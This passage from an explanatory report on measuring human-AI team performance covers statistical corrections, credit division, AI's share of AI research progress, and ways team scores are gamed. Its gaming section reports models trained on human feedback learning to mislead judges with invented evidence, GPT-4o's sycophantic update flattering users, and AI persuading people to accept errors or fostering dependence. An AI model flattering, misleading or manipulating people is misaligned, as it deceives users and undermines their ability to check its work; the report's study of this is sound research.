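A simulated study can still be useful if researchers measure its error. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers can combine the simulated and human results with a simple statistical method that survey researchers call a difference estimator, a version of which is known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference.

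corrected score = simulated mean on all cases + average of (human − simulated) on matched cases

Here, the human score is the score real people achieve working with the model. A matched case is one that both real and simulated users have completed with that model.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. Simulated users do all of them with the model and average 80%. The organisers then pick 100 questions at random and have five people do each one. On these 100, the people average 66% and the simulated users 78%, so the organisers subtract the 12-point difference from 80% to get a corrected score of 68%. This is 2 points above the plain human average because the simulated users scored 2 points lower on the 100 questions than on the full benchmark, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole.

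The simulated users don't have to be accurate on average. If they were another 10 points too optimistic on every question, the first term would rise by 10, the second would fall by 10, and the answer would still be 68%. What matters is whether they find the same questions hard. If human and simulated scores vary equally from question to question, with a correlation of *ρ*, then for a large benchmark

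variance of corrected score ÷ variance of plain human average ≈ 2 × (1 − *ρ*)

With the correlation of 0.63 that Chang and colleagues got from their trained user, the ratio is 0.74, so the organisers could use about a quarter fewer human questions for the same precision. With the 0.41 from their prompted user, the ratio is 1.18, and the correction makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulation would. The correction improves precision only when the correlation is above 0.5.

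Organisers can avoid that loss by applying only part of the adjustment. In the example, they would raise the human average of 66% by *ρ* times the 2-point difference, which gives 67.3% when the correlation *ρ* is 0.63. The ratio becomes 1 − *ρ*², the same factor as for a pre-test, which is 0.60 for the trained user and 0.83 for the prompted one.

Whether this saves money depends on what people cost. Take the trained user, ten simulated conversations per question, and the tutoring prices from SimulatorArena.

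| | People only, 100 questions | Corrected, about 60 questions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers at $5.33 a conversation | $2,665 | $2,499 | 6% |
| Professionals at $50 a conversation | $25,000 | $15,900 | 36% |

The corrected totals include $900 for simulation. The professional's price is based on 20 minutes of work at $150 an hour. The saving is substantial with professionals but barely worth the effort with crowd workers.

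Neither row includes the human conversations needed to train the simulated user. Chang and colleagues needed conversations on 237 questions, more than the whole human sample in this example. Those conversations shouldn't be reused for the correction, because the simulated user will look more accurate on material it has learned from. Training a simulated user makes sense for a benchmark that will run many times, but not for a single test. Organisers could also check whether the model's standalone score would work in place of the simulated one. For Llama, the standalone score had a correlation of 0.61 with team accuracy, so using it in the formula would save nearly as much without a simulated user.

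The matched questions have to be sampled at random, either overall or within each level of difficulty. If organisers gave people only the easy ones, they would measure the wrong error, since simulated users can produce scores that are too high on some tasks and too low on others. The people also have to come from the group the result is meant to describe. A correction based on speakers of standard American English would not fix the score for speakers of another dialect.

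Each new model needs its own human sample. An assistant trained with a simulated user, which was a prompted language model, scored 20 points higher with that user than the original assistant did, but people barely noticed a difference. A correction based on an earlier model's human sample would have left that false improvement in the result.

The formula also accounts only for the random error that comes from the choice of questions. Extra simulated conversations can't make up for having few people, just as extra scans can't make up for having few radiologists.

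## Dividing the credit between person and machine

Suppose a person scores 60 alone, an AI scores 70 alone, and the two together score 75. A manager setting a bonus might want to know how much of the 75 is the person's work, but that can't be determined from these three scores. Removing the person lowers the score by 5, to 70, and removing the AI lowers it by 15, to 60. Those losses add up to only 20, and the scores provide no basis for dividing the other 55 points.

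In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing credit among the members of a team. Each member's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | 60 | 15 |
| AI first | 5 | 70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 32.5 | 42.5 |

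These shares do add up to 75. Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the team's result
- members who would add the same to any team get the same credit
- a member who never adds anything gets nothing
- the credit for two tasks together is the sum of the credits for each

Anyone who thinks these conditions are fair has to accept the shares. But an employer who dismissed the person would lose 5 points, not 32.5. The losses of 5 and 15 are causal findings, provided researchers measured all three scores under the same conditions. The figure of 32.5 is the average of the person's value to a team that has the AI and their value where there is no AI, and no employer is in both situations at once. An employer deciding how much of someone's time to buy would do better to use the production function, which gives the value of one more minute of that person's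 work.

### What the Shapley value hides

For a team of two, the rule comes down to

person's credit = (*T* + *H* − *M*) ÷ 2

AI's credit = (*T* + *M* − *H*) ÷ 2

The gap between the two credits is always *M* − *H*, however well the person and the AI work together. Suppose a company trains its staff to work with the AI, and the team score rises from 75 to 90 while both standalone scores stay the same. The person's credit rises from 32.5 to 40 and the AI's from 42.5 to 50, although only the people changed.

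The shares also depend on which score counts as zero. If the task is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25, the team has earned only 50 points above chance. The person then gets 20 of those points and the AI gets 30, so the person's share falls from 43% to 40%.

The rule can't distinguish between teams that reach the same scores in different ways. In this example, each task is a set of 100 questions.

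| Questions answered correctly by | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Either member alone | 55 | 60 |
| Only the person alone | 5 | 0 |
| Only the AI alone | 15 | 10 |
| Neither alone, but the team together | 0 | 5 |
| Team score | 75 | 75 |

Both teams have scores of 60, 70 and 75, so their Shapley values are identical. The first team succeeds by always picking the better of two answers, which a good selection rule could do without any conversation. The second team answers five questions that neither member could answer alone, so they must have worked them out together. To tell these teams apart, researchers need results for each question, or extra test conditions, such as the one in CentaurEval in which a researcher fixed the AI's procedural failures without helping it solve the task.

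### Separating skill with AI from skill alone

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used results for individual questions to separate a person's ability alone, their ability to work with an AI, and the AI's contribution. They analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The models and subjects match those in the exam-question experiment by Chang and colleagues, so the data probably come from that experiment.

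Their method is a form of item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In simplified form,

log-odds alone = *θ* − difficulty

log-odds with AI = *κ* + *a* − difficulty

Here *θ* is the person's solo ability, *κ* is their collaborative ability, and *a* is the AI's contribution. Two people who both have a *θ* of 0 have the same expected score on a test without AI. On a question of difficulty 1, for example, each has a 27% chance of answering correctly. With an AI whose *a* is 1, that chance rises to 62% for someone with a *κ* of 0.5, but only to 38% for someone with a *κ* of −0.5.

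Dividing the credit still requires a convention, even with this model. If everyone's *κ* were one unit higher and *a* one unit lower, the predictions would be the same, so the researcher must first choose a value for the average *κ*. The AI's contribution then means what it contributes to an average user's work. The difference between two AI systems doesn't depend on this choice, as long as people are randomly assigned to them.

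Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and that Llama raised it by 23. They call this gain synergy, but they measure it against people working alone, so it is uplift. It therefore doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues' results, which show negative synergy with GPT-4o in mathematics and physics.

The most able people did best with AI, while the less able gained most, perhaps partly because they had more room to improve.

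The evidence that *θ* and *κ* are different abilities is fairly strong. A model with both predicted people's answers better than a model with one, by about five times the standard error of the difference. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and believes, seems to set good collaborators apart. People with more of it did better with AI but no better alone. It also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it. This affects how to divide the credit, since a reply may be good only because the person realised what the AI hadn't been told. These results are correlational, so a trial that trained randomly chosen people in theory of mind would better test whether it causes the difference.

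Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed item response theory. A study with hundreds of people is closer to a human test than a leaderboard is, but it covers only two AI systems, which is very few for general conclusions about *a*.

### Addition, substitution and synergy

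In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argued that comparing people with and without AI can't show what kind of gain occurred. The members may each add something separate, the AI may simply replace the person's effort, or the two may produce something that neither had. They propose to distinguish these cases by asking what each member's input reveals about the outcome:

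total information = redundant + unique to the person + unique to the AI + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either member, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Synergistic information therefore differs from synergy defined as *T* minus the better standalone score. A question with two equally likely answers, which contains one bit of information, can illustrate all three kinds of information.

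| Situation | Bits from the person | Bits from the AI | Bits from both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| Only the AI knows it | 0 | 1 | 1 | unique to the AI |
| Each has one fact, and the answer is "yes" if the facts match | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |

Most real tasks mix these kinds. Researchers can measure three quantities (the person's information, the AI's and the total), but the formula has four unknowns, so they need another rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two members' information, which can give odd results. If a person knows the first digit of a two-digit code and the AI knows the second, they share no information, yet under this rule half of the total counts as redundant and half as synergistic. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule may not suit every setting and that some of the alternatives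 are incompatible with one another, so the decomposition, like the Shapley value, involves a choice.

They then apply the idea to the study by Riedl and Weidmann, trying to rule out every explanation except synergistic information.

- If the AI had merely supplied answers, people should not have improved on questions that it couldn't solve alone. They did, by 0.80 on the model's scale (interval 0.59 to 1.01). In log-odds, that would turn a 30% chance of success into 49%.
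- If people had merely repeated what they knew, collaborative ability should have been the same as solo ability.
- If both members had known the same things, the AI should have helped least on hard questions. But people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 31–38% of the hardest questions and only 17–19% of the easiest.

The first of these is the most persuasive, but, as in the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Riedl and Rosas reply to the related objection that the AI might only bring out what the person already half knew. Their framework counts this as synergy by definition, because the knowledge appeared only in the interaction. That is consistent, but it would also count the case of a programmer who spots a bug while explaining it to a chatbot that gives no useful reply. A control group that got a second attempt without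 AI would show how much of the improvement depends on the AI.

They also report that people who scored zero on the theory-of-mind scale gained nothing from AI. The estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a considerable benefit is still possible.

A team can produce synergistic information on some questions without beating the AI overall. It may work out five answers that neither member had, but get ten wrong that the AI had right. The decomposition helps show whether a conversation produced anything new, but a buyer still needs *T*, *H* and *M* to decide whether to pay for it.

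### Automation and augmentation in real conversations

Experiments like these cover a few hundred people, while AI companies have records of millions of conversations. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Two types count as automation, where the user hands over a whole task, or hands it over and passes back only results such as error messages. The other three count as augmentation, where the user develops the work with Claude over several turns, learns something, or gets feedback on their own work.

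In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been ahead in the previous report, but its share fell 4 points while augmentation's rose 5. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, automation was still dominant in the November data.

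These labels describe the form of a conversation. Someone who gets a usable contract from a single request is counted as automating the task and may have saved an afternoon, while someone who spends an hour correcting Claude's misunderstandings is counted as augmented. The records contain no score for the finished work or for what the person would have done without AI, so they can't show uplift. A conversation may also be only a small part of a job. If an architect has Claude convert a table of measurements and then designs the building herself, the index records one automated task.

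The label also doesn't mean augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense, because a user can go back and forth with Claude without doing anything they couldn't do before.

The labels can show how habits change, as long as the product and the classification stay the same. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have caused some of the shift in November. PPC Land attributes a later fall in automation among business customers to a change in how workflows are classified. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic added labels for what each conversation produced and the first results of a survey asking users how AI is changing their work. The output labels bring the index closer to measuring results. The survey adds the users' own view, though people can be very wrong about their own speed, as METR's developers were.

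### AI's share in Anthropic's progress

The division of credit becomes a safety question when the work is AI research, because a developer whose models do more of that work may improve them ever faster. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude's share of the progress could be larger or smaller than this share of the work, depending on which tasks it leads.

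To estimate AI's effect on progress at Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

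The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of current progress, plus whatever it already contributed to the old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a different input, the computing that researchers use to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

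software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and finds that counting this compute separately brings AI's share below 50%.

How much credit AI gets depends on the accounting method. Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour while the company doubles its research compute, and progress doubles as a result. The extra labour alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. Removing the extra labour from the doubled pace would lower it from 2 to 1.37, which is 63% of the gain. The Shapley value averages these two shares and gives labour 55%. If that split applied to METR's 80%, AI's own share would be 44%, in line with Tadepalli's result.

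But if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole gain, since without AI Anthropic would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra compute. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether limiting research compute would slow progress, but it gives AI too little credit if the question is what would have happened without AI.

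The effect on each researcher must also be larger than the effect on the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally, and calculates that doubling overall progress would at first take a four- to nine-fold increase in effective labour. Because new ideas get harder to find, it estimates that the increase needed today is very roughly ten-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve-fold. This agreement gives only limited support to either figure, because the calculation rests on rough assumptions and the staff are judging their own speed.

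Outsiders can't check METR's 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, notes that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic and listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR's team disagreed on some points.

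The redactions may be justified, but they leave the public with an expert opinion about cause rather than a measurement. Full disclosure would not have provided a measurement either, because there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare Anthropic with. Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly choosing some of its research teams to receive the newest model later than others.

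### An enzyme system and a spanning tree

Two discoveries in 2026 show how people divide credit when the result is a single finding and there are no scores to subtract. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team.

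That team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic said in response that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people at Anthropic had guided the search more than the company suggested.

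The dispute involves two questions. One is how much Anthropic's staff contributed, which Anthropic could largely settle by publishing the agents' instructions and logs. The other is how to credit two groups that reach the same result. If they worked independently, removing either group would not have prevented the discovery, so by that test neither contributed anything. The Shapley value gives each group half the credit. Scientists usually credit whoever published first.

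In the other case, the researchers gave most of the credit to an AI model. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network. Researchers had sought for decades an algorithm like this one, which uses no randomness and has a running time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' declaration that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

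Other declarations from the same month describe different divisions of work. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a related problem about spanning trees, Claude Opus 5.5 found an initial, more complicated algorithm and a proof that a version of the problem is hard. The human authors simplified both, replaced part of the algorithm and wrote the paper. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the authors developed the ideas "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", so it is unclear who thought of what.

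These statements are more informative than a percentage because the reader learns which steps each party took. But they are the authors' own accounts, and people who talk a problem through with an AI may not remember where an idea began. One could test the spanning-tree declaration by giving the same model the same problem several times without guidance. If it found the algorithm every time, the three researchers were not needed to discover it. Someone would still have needed to check the proof and put it in a form other computer scientists could follow.

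## How team scores can be gamed

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what people chose it for. This can happen to a team score if organisers or developers, deliberately or not, set up a test that makes a system look more useful than it is. It can also happen if training produces a system that raises the score in ways its developer never intended, such as by flattering the people who rate it.

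*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes the developer's incentive with an economic model. The developer spends money on activities that raise the published score, and does more of each until a further gain isn't worth the cost. It puts no effort specifically into abilities that don't affect the score. The same reasoning applies to uplift, *T* − *H*. A developer running its own trial gains as much from a control group that scores one point lower as from a team that scores one point higher, and a weak control group may cost much less than a better model.

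### Weak control groups, convenient tasks and missing minutes

Suppose, to invent some figures, that people average 78 with a model and well-equipped people without it average 60. The uplift is 18 points, but it could grow without any change to the model if the people without it were less well equipped.

| Trial | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | 78 | 60 | 18 |
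| Control group has no search engine | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| Control group also gets no bonus for good work | 78 | 48 | 30 |
| Fair control group, but only tasks that suit the model | 88 | 58 | 30 |

Weakening the control group doesn't change synergy if the model scores 80 alone, because synergy then compares the team with the model. To inflate synergy, a developer would have to lower the model's standalone score, for example with a poor prompt. A developer could easily do this by accident, since the models' standalone scores depended heavily on the answer format in the exam-question experiment by Chang and colleagues.

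A trial at Anthropic shows how much a result can depend on the help the control group gets. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. In a pilot with 20 people, those with an AI assistant finished much faster (an effect size of 1.11), and 90% of them completed both tasks in time, compared with 60% of the control group. Screen recordings showed people in the control group struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial of 52 people, and the AI group was no longer significantly faster. A developer looking for a large speed-up would have had little reason to add the hints. The hints may not explain the whole change, though, because a pilot of 20 people can easily exaggerate an effect.

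Choosing convenient tasks is an equally effective way to game team scores. In the RealHumanEval study, AI saved programmers time on data tasks but not on algorithmic ones, so a benchmark could show a gain or a loss depending on which tasks it included. CentaurEval openly kept only tasks that AI alone almost always failed, which makes synergy easier to show. Task selection can also change which model ranks first. A weak control group shared by every model adds the same amount to each model's uplift, so it exaggerates how much AI helps without changing the ranking.

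Results measured in time depend on which minutes are counted. Say a job takes an hour by hand, and with AI the person types for 15 minutes, waits for 10 and reads for 20. The true speed-up is 60 ÷ 45, or about 1.3 times, but a developer who counts only the typing can report a speed-up of 4 times. In the Trio trial, people with AI spent less time writing code, but some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. Counting only coding time would have made the AI look more helpful than it was.

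In safety testing the incentive is reversed, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards would prefer the test to show a small uplift. It could get that result by setting tasks too hard for either group, or by failing to stop the control group from using AI. Shen and Tamkin tried to prevent such use, but 35% of the control group used AI in their first pilot and about 25% did in their second.

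### When the person only presses submit

In the pass-through case, the AI does all the work and the person submits its answer. For example, a person who scores 60 alone might be paired with each of two models.

| | Model alone | How people use it | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 90 | they copy its answers | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Model F | 80 | they correct some of its mistakes | 88 | 28 | 8 |

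E ranks first on a leaderboard sorted by uplift, so a "team" benchmark rewards automation. The least skilled people gain most from copying, so a developer could raise E's uplift further by recruiting weaker participants.

A buyer who only wants correct answers may be happy with E. The harm comes from presenting E's 30 points as evidence that it works well with people.

Four people in the Trio trial came close to pure pass-through, asking the assistant only for code and pasting it in. They finished in 19.5 minutes on average, faster than people who used the assistant in any other way, so a benchmark that scored only speed and finished work would have ranked them as the best users. They averaged 39% on a later quiz about the library, which they took without AI.

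### What happened on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented gaming of a leaderboard with human judges happened on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million comparisons of 243 models. They found that the organisers had let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

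A developer could raise its team score by testing many versions of a model and picking the best result. This would work even if all the versions were equally good, because some would score higher by chance. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with 63 people each, the best group would average about 0.25 standard deviations above the typical one, which is more than the true gap between many competing models. Paying the participants $50 an hour for two hours each would cost about $170,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Using larger groups reduces the advantage, which falls to about 0.05 standard deviations with 1,570 people per version.

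Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. The data are useful for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters models on the Arena and began asking questions because the organisers seemed to be showing its model too rarely. This gives those researchers a stake in the outcome.

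Team benchmarks would have a similar problem if only some developers could see the transcripts. The problems caused by the Arena's reliance on votes apply less to team tests. Arena voters can reward an answer for its charm, but when a team test grades the finished work, charm helps only if it improves that work. Tests that ask users how satisfied they were are closer to the Arena. Developers might also privately test many versions of a model to do well on a team leaderboard, but this is still a prediction, and no such leaderboard is yet influential enough to make it very tempting.

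### How training can reward persuasion and flattery

A developer can also get a misleading score without trying to cheat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. But raters have limited time and can judge only what they see, so they may rate an answer that merely looks right as highly as one that is right. The model may therefore improve its ratings by becoming more convincing.

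Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether a story answer was right and ten minutes for a program. After training, the judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models had barely become more accurate. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. Some of the model's arguments used invented evidence.

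When people accept a model's wrong answer, their team misses a chance to correct it. If a model is wrong on a fifth of questions and people accept 41% of those errors, 8% of the team's answers will be wrong because nobody caught the model's mistake. If people accept 65% of the errors, that share rises to 13%.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the training examples no longer held enough information to determine the answer. The model that supplied the rewards never saw the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. With a newer model, full stories and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and without human judges.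 Still, the 2024 experiment is now poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products that learn from their users' reactions.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a clear example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI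 said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Tests with real users did not prevent this. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The Stanford lab recommends A/B tests as a cheap way to run centaur evaluations. These tests would have the same weakness if they measured whether users liked a model rather than what users achieved with it.

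Scoring the team's actual results removes the reward for flattery, but it can still reward persuasion. In the study of bleeding risk that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overrode the AI, so an AI that persuaded them never to override it would have raised their score from 78% to 83%. In the study of spinal X-rays, where clinicians' corrections mostly helped, an equally persuasive AI would have lowered the score from 88% to 78%. Training on team results would favour a persuasive system wherever people's overrides do more harm than good. If unusual cases that the model handled poorly came up later, people would have lost the habit of checking. No one has yet shown this happening in a team evaluation.

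A system could also raise its team score by making people dependent on it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models did worst on supporting users' learning and skills. They showed the desirable behaviour, such as guiding a student towards a solution, in 45.9% of those tests, and avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3%. One language model played the users and another judged the conversations, so the results describe how the models behave, not how they affect people.

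### Better work now, weaker skills later

Measured uplift can rise when people come to depend on a model, even if nobody's work improves. Suppose members of a standing panel score 80 with a model and 60 without it. A year later they still score 80 with it, but only 50 without it because they are out of practice. The uplift has grown from 20 to 30.

School mathematics provides some of the best evidence that help can have this effect. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat, another used a tutor that gave hints designed with teachers' help, and a control group used textbooks and other traditional resources. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*,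 reports that practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chat and 127% higher with the tutor. When students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chat scored 17% lower than the control group. The tutor's hints largely prevented this loss.

A benchmark that scored only the practice sessions would still have ranked the better tool first, since the tutor also produced the higher practice scores. But it would have given the wrong answer on whether the ordinary chat was better than nothing.

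The main Trio trial found a similar loss among working programmers, most of whom had at least seven years' experience. After the two tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower, with an effect size of 0.74. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because people need debugging skills to catch an AI's mistakes.

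Results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes. Four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and took 31 minutes. People chose their own approach, so those who learned more may have been more curious to begin with. They also took the quiz right after the work, and it measured failure to learn a new skill rather than loss of an existing one.

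A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and others, which Sánchez reviews, is a better test of whether experts lose a skill they already have. In the study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study wasn't randomized, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned against blaming AI alone.

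A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
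| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. These results don't directly contradict the Polish ones, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their study could also have missed a modest loss, because some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring another long study, by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

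Some AI help improves people's unaided skill. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone also raised scores on a test without AI. Whether help improves skill seems to depend largely on whether the system supplies the answer or helps the person work it out, and a team score taken during the task can't be used to distinguish the two.

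### Testing the remedies

Few of these failures have appeared in actual team evaluations, and some rest only on evidence from elsewhere.

| Failure | Evidence so far | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly equipped control group | observed, by accident, in Shen and Tamkin's pilot | fixed control group |
| Tasks that suit the tool | observed, and openly declared, in CentaurEval | hidden tasks |
| Missing human time | observed as a recording problem in METR's second trial | reporting human minutes |
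| Pass-through | observed in four people in the Trio trial | human minutes and a standalone score |
| Best of many private versions | predicted; observed on Chatbot Arena | publishing every result |
| Flattery | predicted; observed in ChatGPT | objective outcomes |
| Persuading people to accept errors | predicted; disputed evidence from human judges | objective outcomes and cases the AI gets wrong |
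| Weaker unaided skill | observed in some studies of AI help, absent in others | later unaided tests |

**Later unaided tests** can detect lost skill that the team score misses, but they need a comparison group that did the same work without AI. The colonoscopy studies suggest that timing matters too. A hospital worried about a system failure should test doctors while they still use the AI on most days, but a medical school should test its trainees later to see what they retain. Detecting a loss as large as the one in the Trio trial takes about 29 people per group. Companies can't get this information from their usage records because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, those records show people using the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones.

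**A fixed control group** guards against selective weakening if the organisers run it and every developer has to use it. The organisers should publish its score, tools and pay so that readers can judge whether the comparison was fair. But a group limited to 2024 tools will fall further behind ordinary workers each year, and that alone will increase the measured uplift. Organisers therefore have to choose between keeping the group's tools fixed and updating them to match ordinary workers', or pay to run both groups.

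**Hidden tasks and participants** make it harder to prepare for the test. In Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, a mathematical model shows that a fixed, published set of tasks gives developers no reason to improve at anything else. If the organisers draw tasks at random from a private set, a developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. Each round reveals some of the tasks, though, and under the model's assumptions the limit on the resulting harm grows in proportion to

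tasks revealed ÷ (tasks revealed + all possible tasks)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed per round, this fraction reaches 33% after ten rounds. Revealing only 10 per round keeps it to 9% but makes each round's score about 2.2 times as noisy. Truong and colleagues conclude that organisers have to keep adding new kinds of task.

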